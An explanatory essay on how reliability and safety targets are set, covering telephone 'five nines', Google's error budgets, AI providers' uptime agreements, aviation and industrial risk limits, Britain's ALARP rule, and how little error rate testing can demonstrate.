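Telephone engineers, like the company behind IDx-DR, based the standard for a new machine on the performance of an older one. In the early 1960s, AT&T's Bell System developed a telephone exchange controlled by a single central computer. According to the Bell System Technical Journal's *No. 1 Electronic Switching* (1964), the exchange should be out of service for no more than two hours in its 40-year life and should handle no more than 0.02% of calls incorrectly. Its engineers chose both limits to be "competitive with" the electromechanical exchanges already in use.

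In the older exchanges, losing one control unit only reduced the number of calls the exchange could carry. A failure of the new central computer would have cut off every line, so the engineers duplicated all the essential equipment. For most faults, a spare could take over within a few milliseconds.

### From two hours to five nines

Two hours of downtime in 40 years is three minutes a year, or an availability of 99.9994%. This may be the origin of "five nines", but 99.999% is looser, because it allows three and a half hours in the same period.

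| Availability | Downtime in a year | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 44 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 99.9994% (Bell's limit) | 3 minutes | 15 seconds |

Nobody seems to know who chose five nines as the standard. In *Carrier Grade*, Greene and Lancaster describe asking telecoms experts where it came from, and some replied that there was no such thing. After thirty years in the industry, the two writers knew parts of the story only as "an oral tradition". They think the figure probably began in design specifications for individual pieces of hardware, and that people later applied it to whole networks and to computers. In a 1998 exchange on NANOG, a network operators' mailing list, someone posted a table that assigned five nines to banks and telephone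 companies and six to "God and Norad". Another member offered a table of US government requirements instead, but didn't know "what, if any, study or research went into these definitions".

By then, computer makers were advertising five nines. In *HP'S "5NINES:5MINUTES" Vision Extends Leadership and Redefines High Availability in Mission-Critical Environments* (1998), Hewlett-Packard said it aimed to guarantee five nines by 2000, but only in "pre-defined, pre-tested customer environments". Its guarantee at the time allowed almost four and a half hours of downtime a year. USENIX's *ACME*, a set of conference slides, lists similar claims by Cisco, Microsoft and Sun, and questions whether Hewlett-Packard's guarantee covered application faults or operator mistakes.

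### Meeting the target by counting less

At telephone companies, managers' performance reviews often depended on reaching 99.999% availability. Greene and Lancaster describe how the staff of one voice network kept excluding more kinds of outage from the calculation until the network met the target. They left out scheduled maintenance and counted an outage only from the time someone opened a trouble ticket. Their colleagues on the data network instead measured the percentage of time that customers could use the service.

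The best-known evidence that the telephone network achieved five nines is also doubtful. Kuhn (1997), of NIST, analysed outages from April 1992 to March 1994 and reports an average availability better than 99.999%, but doesn't show the calculation. The outages in Kuhn's table total 17.1 billion customer-minutes. Even spread across all of the roughly 260 million people then living in the US, that is 33 minutes per person per year, about six times what five nines allows. Overloads account for 44% of the total, and Kuhn warns that the overload figures include customers who were not affected. Without overloads, the average is still 18 minutes. The records also leave out outages that affected 30,000 customers or fewer.

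Bellcore, the regional telephone companies' research organisation, had a much lower objective of 99.93% availability for local networks, or about six hours of downtime a year. Kuhn explains this as a balance between cost and what customers would accept. The trade publication Cablefax calls five nines a myth for home telephones, because many things can fail on the line between the exchange and the house. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully claim five nines for a switch even if the people connected to it had only three nines of availability.

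### How Google sets a target

Google has a more deliberate method, which it calls site reliability engineering. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, Google staff credit its founder, Ben Treynor Sloss, with the idea that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost any service.

Google's *Embracing Risk* gives two main reasons not to aim for perfect reliability. First, each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before, and it takes engineers away from building new features. Second, users hardly notice the last few nines, because their phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does. Google found that internet providers typically have error rates between 0.01% and 1%. Even on the best of these connections, a service that fails 0.001% of the time adds only a tenth to the failures a user already sees.

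A team chooses a measure, usually the share of requests that succeed, and sets an internal target for it, called a service level objective (SLO). The target depends on what users expect, whether they pay, and what competitors offer. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than it gave its business software because adding features quickly mattered more.

Google also calculates what another nine would be worth. If a service earns $1 million and every request has equal value, going from 99.9% to 99.99% brings in at most $900 more, so it isn't worth doing if it costs more. This assumes that a failed request loses only its own revenue, but a customer who leaves after a bad outage costs the company much more.

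Some of the numbers are still guesses. Google's *Service Level Objectives* uses a response time of 100 milliseconds as an example and calls the figure arbitrary. It recommends starting with a loose target and tightening it later. It also warns against simply adopting the system's current performance as the target, because that can commit a team to a level it can sustain only with heroic effort.

A service level agreement (SLA) is a promise to customers, usually with a refund or penalty if the company breaks it. The company sets the SLA looser than its internal target, the service level objective (SLO), so that engineers have time to fix a problem before the company owes anyone money.

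### Spending an error budget

A service level objective of 99.95% allows 0.05% of requests to fail, which is called the error budget. A service that handles 100,000 requests an hour, or 72 million in a 30-day month, has a monthly budget of 36,000 failures.

| Event | Failed requests | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | 0 | 36,000 |
| A faulty release fails 2% of requests for six hours | 12,000 | 24,000 |
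| A power failure stops the service for 12 minutes | 20,000 | 4,000 |

Another release as bad as the first would bring the total to 44,000 failures, and the service would miss its SLO. If the SLA promises 99.9%, the company would owe nothing until failures passed 72,000. The team would probably stop risky releases for the rest of the month and work on testing instead.

The error budget settles an old argument between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who keep the service running. Developers can release as often as they like while some budget remains, so they have a reason to test their own work. A power failure also uses up budget, even though no developer caused it, because users suffer either way. Google notes that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

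Google sometimes makes a service less reliable on purpose. Its Chubby service was so reliable that users came to expect more uptime than Google had promised, so Google introduced planned outages.

### What AI providers promise

Companies that build products on a large AI model usually send requests to the provider's servers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026, promises 99.5% monthly uptime for Gemini models, or 95% for some of them. In a 30-day month, 95% uptime allows 36 hours of downtime.

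The definition of downtime makes these promises weaker than they look. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, so a service that failed 4% of requests all month would have 100% uptime. If uptime falls below 99.5%, the customer can claim a credit of 10% of the month's bill, rising to 50% if uptime falls below 95%. The customer has to request the credit within 30 days and supply log files that show the failures. The credit is the only compensation for a missed target.

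OpenAI offers a higher figure to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance. Its *Scale Tier for API Customers* promises 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed, and the smallest purchase for GPT-5.5 costs $22,500 for 30 days. Anthropic's standard service has only "best-effort availability", according to its *Service tiers*. An older Priority Tier, which Anthropic no longer sells, targets 99.5% but doesn't cover recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* states that its faster service has no guaranteed speed for the newer GPT-6 Astra, while some enterprise customers can get credits if GPT-5.6 or an earlier model is too slow.

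Anthropic's own records show that its API, which other companies' software connects to, had roughly two nines of availability during 2026. The periods in this table overlap.

| 90 days to | Claude API uptime | Approximate downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | 99.05% | 20 hours |
| 10 June | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| 26 August | 99.46% | 12 hours |

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports the April figure and calls it substandard for business use. The figures from June (Anthropic, 2026) and August (Anthropic, 2026) are higher but still below 99.5%. Priority Tier customers may have had better availability than these averages, since their requests were handled first. OpenAI warns that its published availability figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, so a customer who paid for 99.9% can't use them to check whether OpenAI delivered it.

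None of these terms sets a limit on wrong answers. Google's agreement counts a request as failed only if the server returns an error code in the 500s, which means the server itself had a problem. A response in which Gemini invents a court case does not count as a failure.

A supplier could promise results instead, for example by charging $2 for each customer query its AI resolves and nothing for the rest. That would give the supplier a reason to improve the AI, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as resolved. A customer who gave up in frustration may look the same in the records as one who got the right answer. A $2 refund would also cover little of the loss if the AI's wrong answer cost the buyer $200.

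### From uptime to correctness

Uptime is easy to measure because software can detect when a server fails to respond, but detecting a wrong answer requires a person or system that can recognise the right one. Google tells its engineers to track correctness, but says meeting a target for it is usually not their job. Suppose an AI service is up 99.99% of the time and 2% of its answers are wrong. Out of a million requests, 100 get no answer and about 20,000 get a wrong one, but an error budget based on uptime includes only the 100.

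Users know about an outage, and can wait for it to end, switch to another supplier or do the work by hand. A wrong figure in a contract may go unnoticed for months while people make further decisions based on it. Both can cost a customer far more than the service credit. A company that pays Google $1,000 a month for Gemini can get back at most $500 under the agreement, and gets nothing for a wrong answer that costs it $50,000. To recover that loss, it would have to rely on other terms in its contract or on insurance.

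Redundancy improves availability more than it improves correctness. If each of two servers is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only 0.0001% of the time, so a second server turns three nines into six. But a second copy of an AI model will often make the same mistake as the first. A different model or a human checker helps more, but only with mistakes it doesn't share with the first model. People who argue that AI agents need three to five nines are therefore asking for something much harder to achieve than the uptime those numbers usually describe.

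### Errors that people can undo

Bell's engineers also set a limit on incorrect results, but it was much looser than their limit on downtime. They allowed the exchange to mishandle one call in 5,000, about 35 times the share of time it could be out of service. They didn't explain the difference, but a caller who reaches a wrong number usually notices at once and can dial again.

Error budgets could suit some of the mistakes AI agents make. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 customer messages a month into departments, and a misplaced message takes three minutes to forward. If the agent stayed within an error budget of 2%, staff would spend at most ten hours a month correcting its mistakes, which may be much less time than they would need to sort everything by hand. Staff would notice most errors because the wrong department would receive the message. If a new version of the agent used up the budget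 by the middle of the month, the company could go back to the old one.

The same budget would be reckless for an agent that can delete records or send money. Google makes a similar distinction for an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to shut down the whole service while they investigate. An agent's developer could likewise set a budget for reversible mistakes and require a person's approval before any irreversible action.

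The same kind of mistake can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. If a message about a late delivery goes to the wrong department, forwarding it corrects the error. Forwarding is not enough if the message contained medical details that the first department should never have seen. An agent's faulty change to a program is easy to reverse on the day it is made, but much harder after the program has spent a month writing bad data. A budget for reversible errors therefore also needs a limit on how long they can go unnoticed.

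## Aviation, nuclear and industrial safety: dividing up a tolerable risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators have to limit how often people may die. They start with a tolerable total rate of harm and divide it among the parts of an aircraft or a plant, so that the engineers working on each part have their own limit. Justifying the total is much harder than dividing it, which is simple arithmetic.

### One in a billion

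The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, wants any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". It interprets this as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s.

| Step | Result | Basis |
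|---|---|---|
| Count severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million flight hours | Accident history, rounded |
| Take the 10% that aircraft systems cause | 1 per 10 million | Rough estimate |
| Require new aircraft to do no worse | 1 per 10 million | Value judgement |
| Divide equally among 100 failure conditions | 1 per billion for each | Assumption |

A failure condition is a dangerous state that one or more faults can produce, such as a total loss of hydraulic power. The current European guidance, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, gives the same derivation and states that regulators "arbitrarily" assumed there were 100 such conditions. Regulators divided the total of one in ten million among the conditions so that engineers could check each one separately, without having to analyse every system on the aircraft together.

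If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions and each only just met the limit, its systems would cause one severe accident per million hours. That is ten times the budget for systems, and equal to the rate the original calculation allowed for all causes together. To stay within the budget, each condition would need a limit of one failure per ten billion hours. In practice, many conditions are probably well below their limits, so the total would be lower, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee that.

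The FAA used the same method to set a limit for small aircraft. According to its *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in restricted visibility, and their systems caused about 10% of these. Dividing by an assumed ten failure conditions gives a limit of one per million hours for each, which is 1,000 times looser than for airliners. Most of this difference comes from small aircraft's worse accident record, which accounts for a factor of 100. A method that starts from past accidents therefore sets the loosest limits for the aircraft with the worst records. The guidance says that small aircraft with considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions may need a stricter limit.

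A one-in-a-billion risk per flight hour adds up over the life of a successful airliner. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. If there are 100 such conditions, the expected number of accidents is nine.

The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that a 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, which it considers consistent with an objective of one fatal accident per million hours. The comparison makes the rate easier to picture, but the FAA's history doesn't mention it as a reason for the objective. The federation also reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities. That limit is based on an assumed number of failure conditions in a large aircraft,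 which may not suit an air taxi.

### What the number leaves to engineers

The FAA says its probabilities are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, it also prohibits designs in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. The manufacturer must therefore provide a backup even for a part it expects to fail only once in ten billion hours.

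Backups can make the calculated probability of failure very low. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, the chance of losing both during a one-hour flight is one in ten billion. But if a fire or a maintenance error disables both once in ten million hours, the real risk is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes instead of just multiplying the two probabilities. European rules also cover backups that have failed unnoticed. If a hidden fault and one further fault could together destroy the aircraft, the chance that the hidden fault is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

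The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, an older European text, explains that software is outside this calculation because it is not feasible to assess how many errors remain after testing.

### Rarer as the harm gets worse

The FAA allows each grade of failure to be about 100 times as frequent as the next more serious grade.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
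| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

This scale is much steeper than the four-to-one weighting Rabanser and colleagues use for AI agents. An aircraft manufacturer also can't make up for a catastrophic failure by avoiding minor ones, because each failure condition must meet its own limit.

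The scale makes no distinctions above two deaths, so a failure that kills everyone on a full airliner has the same limit as one that kills two people. It is therefore little help in deciding how much rarer a larger disaster should be.

Choosing the severity grade can matter more than calculating the probability. Suppose a fault would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots reacted correctly. If the FAA accepts that they will, the manufacturer may be able to classify the fault as major instead of catastrophic, which makes the permitted rate 10,000 times higher. The FAA allows manufacturers to count on the crew if the response doesn't require exceptional skill or strength and doesn't interfere with other safety tasks. Its 2024 guidance also emphasises clear documentation of pilots' response times, as Congress instructed.

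### Integrity levels

Factories and chemical plants use a similar scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, usually called SIL 1 to SIL 4. Each level has one range of failure rates for equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, and another for equipment that acts more often or runs continuously. The two ranges have different denominators.

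| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time it has to act | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

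Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. An automatic valve that releases the pressure may then fail no more than once in 2,000 attempts, which puts it in SIL 3. If the company later changes its process and the pressure rises 50 times a year, a valve with that same failure rate would let the tank burst about once every 40 years, so the failure rate per use is no longer enough to judge the danger.

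The two columns roughly match over a year. At the looser end of SIL 3, a system that fails once in ten million hours has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of failing in a year, close to the 1 in 1,000 in the other column.

Engineers can use the standard to turn a tolerable accident rate into a requirement for a valve, but someone still has to decide that one burst in 20,000 years is tolerable.

### Risks people already take

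In 1969, Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed inferring how much risk is tolerable from people's behaviour. He assumed that society had, through long experience, reached a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. An analyst could therefore compare the death rates and benefits of these activities and use the pattern to judge a new technology. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from hazards that others impose on them, such as a nearby power station.

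Starr also counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used this as a standard for nuclear power. The standard is attractive because anyone who accepts a conventional station seems to have little reason to reject, on safety grounds, a nuclear replacement that would kill fewer people. But the four deaths are a standard of acceptability only if people knew about them and could have chosen otherwise.

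*Note on Starr's analysis* disputes his economics. It splits the value of an activity into the money people spend on it and the cost they assign to its risks. It reads Starr as treating the two as roughly equal, and finds no evident logical basis for doing so. It adds that people may misjudge a risk, or even enjoy it, and that the analyst has to decide what counts as one activity. The death rate for driving, for example, combines sober commuters with drunk teenagers.

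### One in a million

A 1958 US law banned food additives that cause cancer, however small the dose. Congress later allowed farmers to give livestock cancer-causing drugs if an approved test found no residue in the meat. But chemists kept developing more sensitive tests, so meat that passed one year could fail the next. The FDA therefore had to decide how small a residue the test needed to detect.

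In 1973, the FDA proposed limiting a carcinogen to the amount that would give a person a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer over a lifetime. Two National Cancer Institute researchers had used that figure in 1961 as an example of a risk low enough to count as virtually safe. In 1977, the FDA chose one in a million instead, judging that the stricter figure would impose too many limits for too little health benefit. The permitted risk rose a hundredfold in four years, although nothing suggests that public tolerance of cancer risk had risen as much.

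A one-in-a-million estimate of this kind is an upper bound, according to the Open University's teaching material on risk. The real risk is probably much lower and may be zero.

"One in a million" also means different things in different fields. The FDA's figure covers a lifetime, while the British safety limit with the same name covers a single year. Over 70 years, an annual risk of one in a million adds up to about 1 in 14,000, so the British figure allows 70 times as much risk.

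### A thousandth of the existing risk

In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limits as a share of the risks that people living near a nuclear power station already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their average risk of prompt death from other accidents, and the station should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from other causes.

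If 50 in every 100,000 people die in accidents each year, the first goal allows an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. The cancer goal allows more, because cancer is more common. In 1992, British regulators quoted an annual risk of fatal cancer of 1 in 300. At that rate, the cancer goal would allow an annual risk of 1 in 300,000, or about three extra deaths a year in a population of a million.

The argument for a goal like this is that nobody would notice such a small addition to the risks of ordinary life. That may be true for each person, but it isn't a reason to choose 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01%. A goal set as a share of existing risk also gives less protection to people who already face more danger, since 0.1% of a higher risk is a larger added risk.

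### Britain's limits and their reasons

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave a reason for each of its risk figures. In 1986, after an inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

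HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People live with a tolerable risk because they want the benefits, but they expect someone to keep watching it and to reduce it where possible. They are content to leave an acceptable risk more or less as it is.

| Annual risk of death | What it applies to | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should ordinarily face | About the most that any large group of workers in Britain accepts |
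| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large plant | Ten times lower than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear power stations | An inquiry had asked for it, and new stations could broadly achieve it |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | A very small addition to everyday risks, similar to electrocution at home |

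The workers' limit uses reasoning much like Starr's. HSE set the maximum at the level of risk that miners, roofers and offshore oil workers already faced, and noted that only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced higher risks. HSE wrote that the limit for the public clearly had to be at least ten times lower, but it gave no argument for ten rather than five or 50. It pointed out the match with traffic deaths only afterwards ("as it happens"). The benchmark for new nuclear stations depends largely on what engineers could achieve, so it resembles a promise to a sponsor more than a judgement about harm.

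Another proposal from the inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point would have limited the average risk to workers to 1 in 5,000, but HSE rejected it. The average depends on whom the company counts. If 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, adding 900 office staff who face almost none brings the average down to 1 in 10,000 without making anyone safer.

Multiplying aviation's hourly rates by the hours a person flies in a year gives a risk that can be compared with these annual limits. At one severe accident per million hours, and assuming that every such accident is fatal, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would face a risk of about 1 in 1,250, which is close to HSE's limit for workers. A passenger who flies ten hours a year would face 1 in 100,000. An hourly limit allows the same risk per hour for both, whereas an annual limit would require each hour to be safer for the person who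 flies more.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which later extended the approach to other industries, acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. Even in these industries, the average risk was less than a tenth of the workers' limit, though the average can hide small groups in much greater danger.

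HSE also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. It based this limit on a political judgment about one place, the oil and chemical sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

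### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the upper limit and one in a million, British law requires companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company that meets the upper limit must keep making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Suppose 100 workers each face an annual risk of death of 1 in 5,000, and a machine guard would halve that risk for the next 20 years. The guard would prevent an average of 0.2 deaths. If the analyst values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The company should clearly fit a guard that costs £300,000. It should probably also fit one that costs £600,000, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could refuse to spend £20 million. For costs between £600,000 and £20 million, the decision depends on how large a disproportion counts as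 "gross".

The burden of an improvement can include time and trouble as well as money, an idea that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) doesn't consider whether a company can afford the improvement, so a struggling company has to meet the same standard as a rich one.

Inspectors usually don't need such calculations. HSE first expects companies to follow recognised good practice, whatever the estimated risk, and finds that this is enough in most cases. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be fitted even if someone uses the machine for only a minute.

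ALARP therefore allows different levels of risk in different places. A risk of 1 in 50,000 may be lawful at an old plant where improvements would be very expensive, and unlawful at a new one where a cheap valve would reduce it. The requirement also becomes stricter as technology improves. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust to either costs or technology, and it gives a company that has met it no reason to reduce the risk further.

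The drawback is uncertainty about when to stop reducing risk. The interim report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government set up to review nuclear regulation, says that the way companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages a culture of risk aversion and adds to costs and delays. Stop Sizewell C, a group that campaigns against a new nuclear station, argues in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that regulation is already generally proportionate and that the taskforce's language helps politicians undermine legal safeguards.

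The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, the lawyer Nail (2025) thinks the recommendations on proportionality matter well beyond the nuclear industry, because the gross disproportion test applies to health and safety law in general. The prime minister accepted all the taskforce's recommendations and promised legislation, according to *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) by the think tank Policy Exchange.

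### Two railway rules

European railway engineers have two other ways to set a total. A French rule requires a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as the one it replaces. A driverless metro could cause more accidents at the doors than the old one if it prevented enough collisions to compensate. Regulators don't have to decide how many deaths are tolerable, because they use the old system's number. The rule works only if a comparable old system exists, and it preserves whatever was wrong with the old level of safety. Aviation's calculation has the same weakness, since it also requires new aircraft to be at least as safe as earlier ones.

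Under a German rule, a new system must not add noticeably to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, which is older children. HSE's document puts the chance that a 20-year-old man in Britain will die within a year at about 1 in 1,100, and the chance is lower still for children.

Suppose that 200 in every million older children die each year, and that the rule allows a new railway to add up to 5% to this. The limit for the railway is ten deaths a year per million people exposed, or 1 in 100,000. For someone who spends 500 hours a year on trains, that is 1 in 50 million per hour. Engineers can divide this hourly budget among the signals, brakes and doors, much as aviation regulators divide theirs among failure conditions.

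With an allowance of 5% each, 20 such systems could double the children's death rate. Someone has to choose the percentage, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to choose 0.1%. But this rule doesn't depend on how dangerous earlier railways were, and it becomes stricter as medicine reduces child deaths. It would also allow a more dangerous railway in a country where more children die, which is hard to defend.

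### Consent and fairness

Most of these totals depend in some way on risks that people already live with. The main criticism is that people may live with a risk without having agreed to it. A miner may have no other job available, and a family near a chemical plant may not know the danger. Even if everyone knows, the benefits may go to someone else. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people just below it while people much further away share the benefits.

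The total number of deaths alone can't settle this. A plant that exposes 1,000 neighbours to an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year, and so does a plant that exposes a million people to a risk of 1 in 10 million. An analyst who only counts deaths would rate them equally, but each neighbour of the first plant bears 1,000 times as much risk.

Limits on individual risk prevent the worst unfairness. HSE describes them as a matter of equity, because everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and above the limit no benefit to others can normally justify the risk. They still allow a company to impose a risk just under the limit on people who gain nothing from it, although applying ALARP should lower the risk further.

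Economists also reply that workers, at least, seem to know about the dangers of their jobs and receive extra pay for them. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* cites studies in which American workers who faced an extra 1 in 100,000 annual risk of a fatal accident earned about $61 more a year. For 100,000 such workers, that is $6.1 million for one expected death, and government agencies use such figures to decide which safety measures are worth paying for. Critics dispute this approach, and even if it works for employees, a plant's neighbours don't receive the extra wages.

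HSE says that experts shouldn't decide alone, and that public debate, elected representatives and legal processes are the only way to settle how society should share out large risks and benefits. The inquiries at Sizewell and Hinkley Point gave objectors a chance to challenge the numbers, a chance they don't have under Starr's method. But this consent is collective, so a local resident can lose the argument and still have to live with the plant.

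Public debate can also lead to stricter rules than the death rate alone would suggest. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. The government proposed a licensing system for companies that run such activities, although the historical risk of death was low and regulators normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. The public supported the proposal in a consultation, and licensing began in 1996. HSE says this happened because people expect a very high standard of care from organisations that take responsibility for the young.

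## How small an error rate testing can show

A regulator can set a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but a tester can only run a system for so many hours and count the failures. If there are none, the failure rate is probably low, and a longer test can show that it is lower still.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

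A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that a system is better than that. Its chance of getting through 300 is only 5%. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

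p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If there is one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7 at 95% confidence, because the upper limit is now the error rate at which one failure or none would happen 5% of the time.

| Failures in the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below one in a million |
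|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 10.5 million |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a test of 300 trials produces one failure, and the tester runs another 170 or so to reach the figure in the next row. A system that fails 1% of the time can now pass with no failures in 300 trials or with one in about 470, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

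Short tests also reject good systems. A system with a 0.5% failure rate fails half as often as a 1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the test allows five failures in 1,050 trials, its chance of passing rises to 57%.

### A million years of testing

To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years with a single copy of the system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a similar case, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers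 can rarely afford more than ten.

They also looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement so far. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

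Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

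A long test might not reveal the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a shared failure. If the tester then assumed the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate would be more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli identify an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching their target takes about 16 months. The exception doesn't help aircraft makers, because a flight control computer receives at least ten inputs a second. It could help with a system that makes a few important decisions, if someone can quickly tell whether each one was right.

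### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know things about a system beyond its test results. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask how much this other knowledge adds. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives.

If a program runs for t hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give it even odds of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To justify even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion or begin with strong reasons for confidence.

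A company's record is one possible reason to expect its next project to meet its reliability target. If its last ten projects all met theirs, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft. The calculation also assumes that the projects are alike and that the first ten are known to have succeeded.

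A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but it can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Proof is harder for neural networks. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small network for avoiding mid-air collisions, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of modern AI models.

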